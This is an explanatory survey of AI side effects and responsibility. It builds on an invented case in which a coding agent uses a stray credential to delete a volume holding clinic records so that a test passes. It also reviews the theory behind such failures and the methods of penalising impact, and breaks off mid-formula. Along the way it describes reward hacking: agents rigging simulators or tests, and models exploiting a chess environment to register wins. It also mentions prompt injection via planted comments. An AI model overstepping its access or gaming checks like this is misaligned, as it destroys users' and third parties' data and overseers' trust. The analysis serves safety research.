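# Side effects of capable AI systems in environments not built for them, and who is responsible for the harm

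## What a side effect is, and who is involved when an AI agent causes harm

In research on AI safety, a side effect is a change to the world that is not part of a system's objective and that somebody has reason to object to. The objective is whatever people have told or trained the system to achieve, and it leaves out much of what they care about. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot told to be as quick as possible, which may spill coffee on the carpet or run over a cat because its orders do not penalize either. Side effects have become a more practical problem as companies connect language models to tools such as a command line or a browser. Such a model, which people in the field call an agent, can take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one.

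Suppose a company keeps appointment records for medical clinics, and one of its engineers asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, a short program that checks whether part of the software works. The agent works out that the test fails because the storage volume it writes to is full, but it doesn't have permission to empty the volume. It searches the project's files and finds an unrelated old script containing a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. The agent uses the credential to delete the volume, creates an empty one with the same name and runs the test again, and the test passes. But the company's production system, the live system that the clinics depend on, also used the deleted volume, so the clinics' records are gone.

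An optimiser is a system that searches for actions that score well on an objective. It is stronger when it can find and carry out more options. The agent here is fairly strong. A weaker program would have reported that the disk was full and stopped.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) sorts side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the system could have done its task without them. The deletion is irreversible if the company kept no backup, and it was avoidable, since the agent could have asked the engineer to make room. It also did not interfere with the task, which matters because side effects of that kind are hard to identify at design time, and here the only signal anyone was watching was the test, which passed. The paper also distinguishes observing a change from recognising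 it as unwelcome. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are bad.

### Instruction and access

An agent's access may let it do more than its instructions call for. The engineer's instruction concerned one test, but the key gave the agent access to the company's live storage. A task's scope is the set of systems and actions it permits, whether or not anyone has written them down.

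Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them. They describe each delegated task by an "authorization contract" with three parts: the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that fall outside it. They judge every run against the criteria and the list separately, without considering harm, so an agent can complete a task and still exceed its authority. In their opening example, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and the agent deletes a few promotional messages. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has still exceeded its authority because the decision to delete them was hers. Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, and did so about as often when the action caused no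 direct harm as when it did.

Ordinary software uses a table of permissions to define who may do what. A request in plain language defines much less, because users rarely list which actions are off-limits (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Overeager Coding Agents*). Companies don't want users to have to list them, either. OpenAI, for example, writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

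Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded 143 out-of-scope actions by three commercial coding agents. Of these, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, one request asked for stale experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, but the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own to be deleted. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and reran the tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. That is a strong result for anyone who can write the rules beforehand, but the researchers took theirs from the answer key, and the engineer in the invented case had no answer key. To forbid the deletion explicitly, she would have had to know about a key in a script she may never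 have opened.

### Four accounts of the same deletion

Here, words such as "believed" and "knew" describe what information an agent had and how its actions depended on it, not whether it has experiences. Investigators who had the agent's complete log might find one or more of four faults.

The objective may have omitted the contents of the volume. The engineer asked for a passing test, and neither her request nor the model's training gave those contents any weight. In that case, the log would show the agent comparing ways to free up space without ever considering what was stored there. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user intends, because it leaves out constraints she takes for granted and options she has already rejected. There is a formal argument that strong optimisers tend to sacrifice whatever an objective leaves out. One proposed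 remedy, the impact penalty, subtracts from the objective in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings.

The agent may instead have been wrong about where it was. The volume had "test" in its name, and the log contains a line to the effect that this was test storage and safe to clear. An agent with that belief would have deleted the volume, and the clinics' records with it, even if its objective placed enormous weight on live data. An accurate label might have prevented the deletion. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects can arise even when the objective matches the user's goals, because the system's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete.

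A third possibility is that the environment allowed more than its owner thought. The company's staff were sure that the key opened only test storage, but it opened everything. A setting that makes an environment behave differently from what its owners believe is a misconfiguration. It explains why the delete command worked but not why the agent issued it, so it can accompany any of the other faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safeguard for its coding agent, lists four reasons for dangerous actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, and a misaligned model. The list omits misconfiguration because it covers only why an agent attempts a dangerous action.

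Finally, the agent may have known the limit and crossed it. The project contained a notice forbidding the use of keys from old scripts, and the agent read it, noted that it applied, and used the key anyway. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive, and they do not require concealment. To prevent mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release. For misalignment, they also recommend security measures that treat the system like an untrusted insider.

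The invented case falls between omission and knowing breach. Anthropic would call it overeager, meaning that the agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. The company's own example is an agent that uses a credential it found. Nobody had forbidden using the key, but the agent had already learned that it lacked permission to empty the volume, and the key's presence in an unrelated file strongly suggested that nobody had issued it for this job. It is a matter of judgement whether such a strong hint amounts to knowledge of a limit, and that judgement determines whether the deletion looks like a breach of the instructions or the result of a gap in them.

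An investigator needs to see what an agent had read and written before it acted, because the command alone will not show why the agent issued it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in small simulated grids, one of which contained a tile that could shut the agent down. One model scored close to the maximum on the hidden safety measure, which rewarded agents for not evading the shutdown, but its step-by-step record showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. A similar misunderstanding can also lead an agent to behave badly.

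### Reward hacking, misuse and incompetence

If the agent had rewritten the test so that it always passed, that would have been reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective by a route its designers did not intend. *Social Impact* gives the example of a delivery robot that throws the post in the bin so that none is left undelivered. Reward hacking typically harms the person who set the task, who is left with a worthless result. In the invented case, the agent did make the repair, but it caused damage elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and uses "specification gaming" for the wider habit of meeting the letter of an objective without its purpose.

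*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* uses the term "reward hacking" more broadly, to include cases where an agent satisfies the prompt but violates the user's intention. The deletion counts as reward hacking in that sense. Qu and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from overstepping authority, because an agent can overstep its authority when there is no reward to game. The narrower usage is more helpful for questions of blame because it separates cheating on a task from harming bystanders while doing the task properly.

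Misuse begins with a person's bad intent. If the engineer had been about to leave for a competitor and had told the agent to wipe the records, the deletion would have been the objective rather than a side effect. OpenAI's published rules for its models (2025) likewise separate errors in carrying out a task from harm caused by following a harmful instruction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases by the intent of whoever deploys the agent, and adds that a harmless intent does not decide whether that party is responsible. The bad intent can also come from an outsider, who might plant a comment in the old script telling any agent that reads it to delete the volume. In such an attack, known as prompt injection, the engineer would be as much a victim as the clinics.

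Plain incompetence is a failure of skill. The agent in the invented case was competent at nearly everything it tried, but an agent that mistyped the path while trying to clear a temporary folder would have destroyed the same records. Unlike the other failures, incompetence should become rarer as models improve, and Shah and colleagues name better capabilities as one of the main remedies for AI mistakes.

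### The parties and what each controls

Five parties are involved when an AI agent causes harm. An organisation can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a developer that tests its own model is also the operator of that test.

| Party | In the invented case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The laboratory that trained the model | Training, default behaviour, warnings about known weaknesses |
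| Evaluator | A firm that tested the model before release | The test environment, and what the developer learns from it |
| Operator | The records company | The agent's tools, credentials, network access, approval steps and supervision |
| User | The engineer | The request, and replies to any questions from the agent |
| Injured third party | The clinics and their patients | Very little before the event, beyond the choice of supplier and copies of their own |

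The names for these parties vary between sources. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses "system deployer" for the party that builds and runs the system around a model. In the EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is roughly the table's developer and a "deployer" is roughly the table's operator. The Act also uses the term "operator", but more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others.

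Arguments about blame start because several parties have some control over what an agent does. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the assistant from making purchases, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. The same arguments can be made about the deletion of the clinics' records.

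The parties' knowledge is just as uneven. Chocron and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a company hosts the model and an operator runs the agent on its own machines. The host can see the text going into and out of the model and the account behind it, but not what the agent does in the world. The victim can see the damage but can't trace it to an account. The clinics at least know whose storage they were using, while a stranger whose server an agent had damaged might not have even that information.

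### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm in human-AI military teams, uses questions from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Causal responsibility is about which event caused another, moral responsibility is about who is answerable for what happened, and legal responsibility is about who is liable. The declaration also includes a question about whose role gave them a duty to do something.

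*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions for each, building on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. For causation, it suggests asking whether something was a "necessary element of a sufficient set". In the case of the lost records, the set consists of a key that opened the live volume, a script that exposed the key, a delete command from the agent, and the lack of both an approval step and a backup. Together these were sufficient for the loss. Without any one of them, the rest would not have been, so each is a cause. The test counts the agent's action as a cause but does not rank the causes.

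A party is morally responsible for a harm only if it was a cause of the harm, could have acted otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care. Suppose the programmer who left the key in the script did so long before anyone at the company used agents. That was careless, but the programmer could hardly have foreseen software that reads every file and tries what it finds. The manager who recently gave the agent the whole project without checking for stray keys has a weaker excuse. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They report that this is the dominant view among philosophers. If no person meets the conditions either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

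No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, according to Porter and colleagues, so legal liability has to fall on people or organisations. To establish negligence in a common-law country, the clinics would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the duty covered that kind of loss. A contract claim requires only a broken term, but the clinics have a contract with the records company and presumably none with the laboratory that trained the model. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can also be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is compatible with vicarious responsibility if the condition applies to the employee, whose wrong the law then attributes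 to the employer.

This invented case cannot answer two questions. The first is whether greater capability makes such harm more likely. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) raises the concern that AI systems' impact grows with their capability, and that a very capable system could wreak havoc while pursuing an imperfect objective. But a more capable agent than the one at the records company might have checked what else was using the volume before deleting it. The second question is who should be accountable to the clinics.

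## Theory: why strong pursuit of an incomplete objective causes side effects

The argument that more capable systems do more unintended harm predates the research field that now studies it. It combines the fact that instructions leave things out with a claim about how a powerful search affects what they omit. Researchers have formalized the argument mathematically in recent years. Their proofs hold only under certain assumptions, so the dispute about real agents is mostly over whether the assumptions apply to them.

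### From Wiener to Russell

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) makes an early version of the argument. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote it when a checkers program could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He imagined a bottle factory whose program aims for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules in a way that destroys the country.

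Wiener also worried about machines' speed. A slow machine with a wrong purpose is only a nuisance, because people can watch what it does and correct it or switch it off. When a machine acts faster than people can watch, they lack the information they need to intervene. If its action is also irrevocable, Wiener concluded, the purpose has to be right from the start, and not "merely a colorful imitation" of what people desire.

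*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) extended the problem to software. It describes a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. The deletion of the clinics' records was very similar. The example is relevant to blame as well as cause, because it is hard to call a failure unforeseeable when it has been in print since 1994.

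Their remedy was to give the agent two kinds of standing constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint takes priority over any order. For example, if it protects files that are not on tape, and the agent can free space only by deleting such files, the agent must copy them to tape first or refuse the order. Under a "restore" constraint, the agent cleans up afterwards, for example by compressing files again once it has searched them, unless doing so conflicts with the order itself. Both constraints use the state of the world at the time of the order as the baseline, so the agent doesn't have to repair what others have broken. The planning program checks each action against the constraints before adding it to the plan.

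The scheme assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world while it works. Weld and Etzioni listed relaxing these assumptions among their open problems. An agent that mistook the clinics' volume for test storage would have passed the check and deleted it. Someone also has to write the list of protected conditions, which can be as incomplete as the objective.

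Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives" as means to their goals, including a drive to acquire resources. Even a system with a harmless goal would therefore need careful design to keep it from doing harm. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both, which it could achieve by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The harm comes from competition for resources and requires no hostility toward the people who own them.

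In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

A system has a reason to change a variable its objective ignores only when the change yields a little more of something the objective rewards. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a system that maximises the number of smiles. It makes each smile as small as possible, because more small smiles fit into the same space. The article argues that such results differ from a random misreading of an ambiguous order because the highest-scoring solution systematically lies at the edge of what is possible.

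*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions how far the claim extends. The claim is likely true when the objective drives some variables to unusual values, but less obvious when plausible values are enough. A system told to make a hundred widgets has less reason to go to extremes than one told to make as many as it can. As the title indicates, though, a modest target can still be dangerous. A system that must make exactly a hundred widgets every day, without fail, has a reason to control the suppliers, the power supply and anyone who might interrupt production.

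### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the loss must happen. Their model has a person and a robot, and makes four main assumptions:

- The person values a number of attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes draw on shared, limited resources. Once all the resources are in use, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
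- The robot's objective includes some of the attributes but not all of them.
- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually raises its score as high as the world allows.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes to the world settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve its score, so the state would not be final.

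The lowest possible level of an attribute might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the person's losses have no limit, provided that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to the person than the last, relative to the resources it takes. The loss then follows whichever attributes the person puts in the objective and however the robot searches. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximise some incomplete objective while regularly returning the person to an acceptable state.

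In a simple example, an agent splits ten units of a resource between speed *s* and safety *m*. The true value to the person is ln *s* + ln *m*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before. The agent's objective includes only speed. The agent starts with one unit on speed and nine on safety.

| Speed (the agent's score) | Safety | True value |
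|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to the midpoint, the agent does what the person hoped. After that, each unit moved to speed does more harm than good, and by nine units the whole gain is gone. Near the end, the speed score hardly changes, while every tenfold cut in safety lowers the value to the person by about another 2.3, without limit. An agent too weak to get past five units would only help. In this model, more power first helps and then harms, but the agent's score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the change.

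Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only two of the four in the objective. Total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two the designer picks. However, the theorems don't specify when the decline begins. With a fairly good objective and a slow agent, it might begin long after people have stopped using the system.

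The requirement that a missing attribute can fall far enough matters most in badly configured environments, because a working lock or permission can keep the attribute from falling. If the person reserves three units for safety and the agent cannot touch them, the agent stops at seven units of speed, where true value is 3.04, not far below the best possible. The objective is still incomplete, but the environment makes up for most of the omission. If the owner wrongly believes the lock is in place, the agent continues towards ten units of speed. An incomplete objective or a misconfiguration can therefore look harmless when the other is absent.

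Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first of two remedies is to make the robot keep constant every attribute missing from its objective, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. In the speed example, though, the robot could do nothing, because all ten units are in use and speed can grow only if safety falls. They also point out that keeping a large set of unlisted attributes constant would be hard for a robot. Impact penalties approximate this remedy in practice.

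The second remedy is to let the person change the objective regularly. If the robot might waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees no loss. If it is efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from a missing attribute goes into one in the objective, the person can always direct it towards what she currently values most per unit of resource. At the start of the example that is speed, because another unit of speed is worth far more to her than another unit of safety. At the midpoint the two are worth the same, and she should stop the robot. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to see the world's current state, which was Wiener's point about speed. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in theory, but requires the assumptions of both.

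### Goodhart's law

Economists had noticed something similar in monetary policy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi and co-authors to describe how badly a measure can fail.

Training a model amounts to selecting one that scores well from a vast number of possible models. Each candidate's score is its true worth plus an error. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for both high worth and large errors, and the outcome depends on which has more extreme values. If extreme worth is more common than extreme error, selecting for even higher scores remains useful, which is known as the benign case. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further selection first becomes useless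 and then harmful, meaning that the expected worth of the chosen model falls as its score rises. For example, if true worth varies only modestly while a few candidates have enormous errors, the top scorer is almost certainly one of those few.

Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences have many dimensions along which an objective can be wrong. They add that nobody can find the turning point in advance, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, for example by ending training early or restricting the size of the model. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions. No one can write true worth as a formula, so no one can measure how its extremes compare with those of the error. That supports caution, but it also means that calling the harmful case a plausible default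 is a judgement that the mathematics does not prove.

### Objectives written for another environment

The models so far take it as given that the objective is incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues observed that a designer writes an objective with a particular environment in mind, where it may work perfectly. They proposed that an agent should treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wants in that environment only.

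Their main example is a robot that crosses terrain to reach a target. The designer had in mind terrain with dirt paths and grass but no lava, so her objective rewards the robot for keeping to the paths and leaves lava out. When the robot meets lava, an ordinary optimiser gives lava a weight of zero and takes the shortest route across.

Inverse reward design replaces that reading with an inference. The agent assumes that the better the behaviour an objective would produce in the environment the designer had in mind, the more likely she was to write it. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to infer which true objectives could have led her to write this one. Lava is harmless under some of these and terrible under others, because they all produce the same good behaviour on terrain without lava. The agent therefore remains uncertain about lava and goes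 around it, since that route is acceptable even under the worse possibilities.

This explains why the agent at the records company was wrong to treat "make the test pass" as a complete objective. The engineer made her request with a project that used test storage in mind. The agent could learn from it how to repair code in that setting, but almost nothing about the value of live records, so her silence about them should have made it cautious.

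The method can be too cautious, since a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a new bridge as well as lava. It also depends on the agent noticing that something is new. A volume with "test" in its name looks like the environment the engineer had in mind, so an agent that took the label at face value would have had no uncertainty in its calculations to act on.

### Catastrophe through competence

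The most pessimistic recent version of this argument is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper calls an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they are risky because they place no limits on the method.

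The paper defines a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of a system that knows nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The far lower baseline is the value of a highly capable system pursuing an arbitrary objective, which would change the world beyond recognition. A catastrophic system therefore does worse than one that does nothing useful.

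The main theorem gives the least amount of information about people's wishes that an objective must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation it is

bits required ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*(*v*, *q*)

Here *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of causing any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. The threshold is *v*, and *q* is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. *D* is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, and it grows as *q* approaches zero. In words, the designer has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, even though these are rare, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

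Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. Specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might include millions or billions of outcomes, so no designer could supply it. In their example of a possible failure, the agent's objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand. An incompetent agent would be safe because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

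The proof assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then finds the best possible strategy for that objective. It also assumes that the value of an outcome is independent of whether the agent can attain it and of the value of any other outcome.

The last condition is the most doubtful, because people who learn that one blackout is bad can infer a lot about other blackouts. A second theorem relaxes this condition by sorting outcomes into groups, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of acceptable groups required could still be enormous, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

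The size of the bound also depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. With a threshold of 0.5, a *q* of 0.01 and a *p* of one in a million, the formula gives a requirement of about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes terabytes. They are that rare if an outcome is an exact record of everything that happens on a power grid, but this is much less clear if all that matters is whether the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt.

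The paper's conclusion about capability is more hopeful than its title. Marklund and colleagues give the name "Goldilocks' Law" to a further theorem about an agent that is penalised for departing from harmless baseline behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some objective and some strength of penalty exist with which the agent does better than the baseline, provided only that some baseline behaviours are sometimes better than others. This generalises the rising half of the speed example, but the theorem does not specify the right strength. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by ending its training early, and both sacrifice some of what the system could have achieved. Marklund and colleagues see promise in an alternative, which is to have the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works.

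### Accidents that need no optimiser

While these arguments place the fault in the objective, the sociologist Charles Perrow placed it in the surroundings. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop or substitute something else. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents in which several small failures combine, whatever anyone does. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

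At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other readings seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow objected to inquiries that treat such decisions as plain operator error, because the decisions made sense given what the instruments showed.

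The loss of the clinics' records closely fits Perrow's description. The stray key, its excessive access, the shared volume and the misleading name were all ordinary lapses that might have been there for years. The system was tightly coupled because deletions take effect at once and nobody had kept a copy. Perrow's theory would predict trouble at this company even if it had never bought an agent.

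An optimiser triggers these problems sooner. Human employees rarely try a key from an unrelated script on a storage volume, so a harmful combination of settings can go unnoticed for a long time. A program that reads every file and tries whatever might work will test many more combinations, faster than staff can follow. Perrow was also sceptical of adding safety devices, because each adds parts that can interact in new ways.

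Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control disputed Perrow's pessimism. They pointed out that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few serious accidents, and credited constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's categories are also loose enough that almost any accident looks complex afterwards. For questions of blame, the theory is mainly useful as a warning against looking only at the last actor in the chain, whether that is a control-room operator or an AI agent.

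### Where the assumptions fail

The formal results assume that an agent gives no weight to what its objective leaves out. But a language model learns a good deal about what people object to from human writing, and further training usually teaches it more. In the speed example, suppose nobody mentions safety but the agent gives it a tenth of the weight it gives speed, and so maximises ln *s* + 0.1 ln *m*. It then stops at about 9.1 units of speed, with a true value of 2.11. That is slightly worse than the starting point, but the loss is no longer unlimited. With a quarter of the weight, it stops at eight units and a true value of 2.77, which achieves more than half of the possible gain.

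Ordinary norms can prevent the worst outcomes even if they are incomplete and weakly held, but only for the attributes they cover, because the theorem still applies to any attribute given no weight. They also don't help an agent that has mistaken medical records for test data.

When an agent can ask questions, its objective doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect better results when people can correct the objective along the way, as do Marklund and colleagues. This helps only if the agent asks before it does something irreversible and the person knows the answer. The engineer might well have agreed if the agent had asked her whether it could clear "the test volume". Frequent questions are also a problem, because people who are annoyed by warnings tend to click through them. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find an agent that guards them against their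 own mistakes "extremely annoying".

The assumption that a system can choose from a wide range of actions has drawn the sharpest criticism. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to the chess robot example, arguing that a chess program searches only chess moves and so can never find the option of robbing a bank. In the paper's view, replying that a program might search more widely assumes the conclusion. It would be unsurprising, for example, if a military drone that can identify and kill people killed its opponent after being taught chess.

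This objection is right about ordinary chess programs, which can only move pieces, but some newer agents can do more. Maier and colleagues report that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, when told to win against a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win after inferring that they could not beat the engine by legal play. Nobody has listed all the actions available to an agent with a command line, and a misconfiguration adds more without anyone knowing. The objection therefore works better as advice to operators than as a refutation, because an agent with few options is safe only as long as its options really are few.

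Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that additional resources or freedom of action may become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers dispute the claim that such subgoals are inevitable.

It is also unclear whether current agents are optimisers in the sense the theorems require. Marklund and colleagues note that companies usually train a model and then deploy it in a fixed state, so it is not explicitly maximising anything while it works. It may still behave as if it were, and they leave open the question of when that happens. Some experiments suggest that failures on hard tasks are more often incoherent than directed at a goal. If so, the theorems describe a danger that grows as agents become more consistent, while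 Perrow's account already applies to agents that act quickly, take many actions and sometimes make mistakes.

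## Simulation experiments: penalising side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested that a robot should hold constant everything its objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already made a looser version of this idea prominent. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase but could not list every such harm, so the paper proposed penalising change to the environment in general. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

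With an impact penalty, the agent's reward at each step is:

adjusted reward = task reward − weight × measured change

A designer using the formula has to choose a baseline to compare the world with, a way to measure the difference, and a weight for the penalty. A bad choice can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this baseline will resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the dish is not in its way. It usually left the dish alone when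 there was no penalty, but took it off the belt when penalised for options lost relative to the starting state, because nobody could restore the dish once the customer had eaten it.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This baseline does not penalise the agent for failing to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts the intact vase as a change and deducts points at every step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

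Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, and has no reason to reverse it. However, the comparison has to cover several future steps. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, doing nothing would not save it.

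Doing nothing can also cause harm, which can make it a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so the baseline is a crash and the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases might leave neither usable. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a safe but clumsy way of doing the task as the baseline instead, which requires already having such a method.

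### The measure of difference

A designer could count the features of the world that differ from the baseline, but the result depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan might count as constant change or as no change. A count also fails to distinguish between moving a box and wedging it permanently into a corner.

Another option is to penalise the agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

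Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures how many options the agent has closed off:

change = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *b* is the baseline state, and *R*(*s*, *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. *R* is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. With a discount of 1% per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage.

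Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that alters how well it could pursue them:

change = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)

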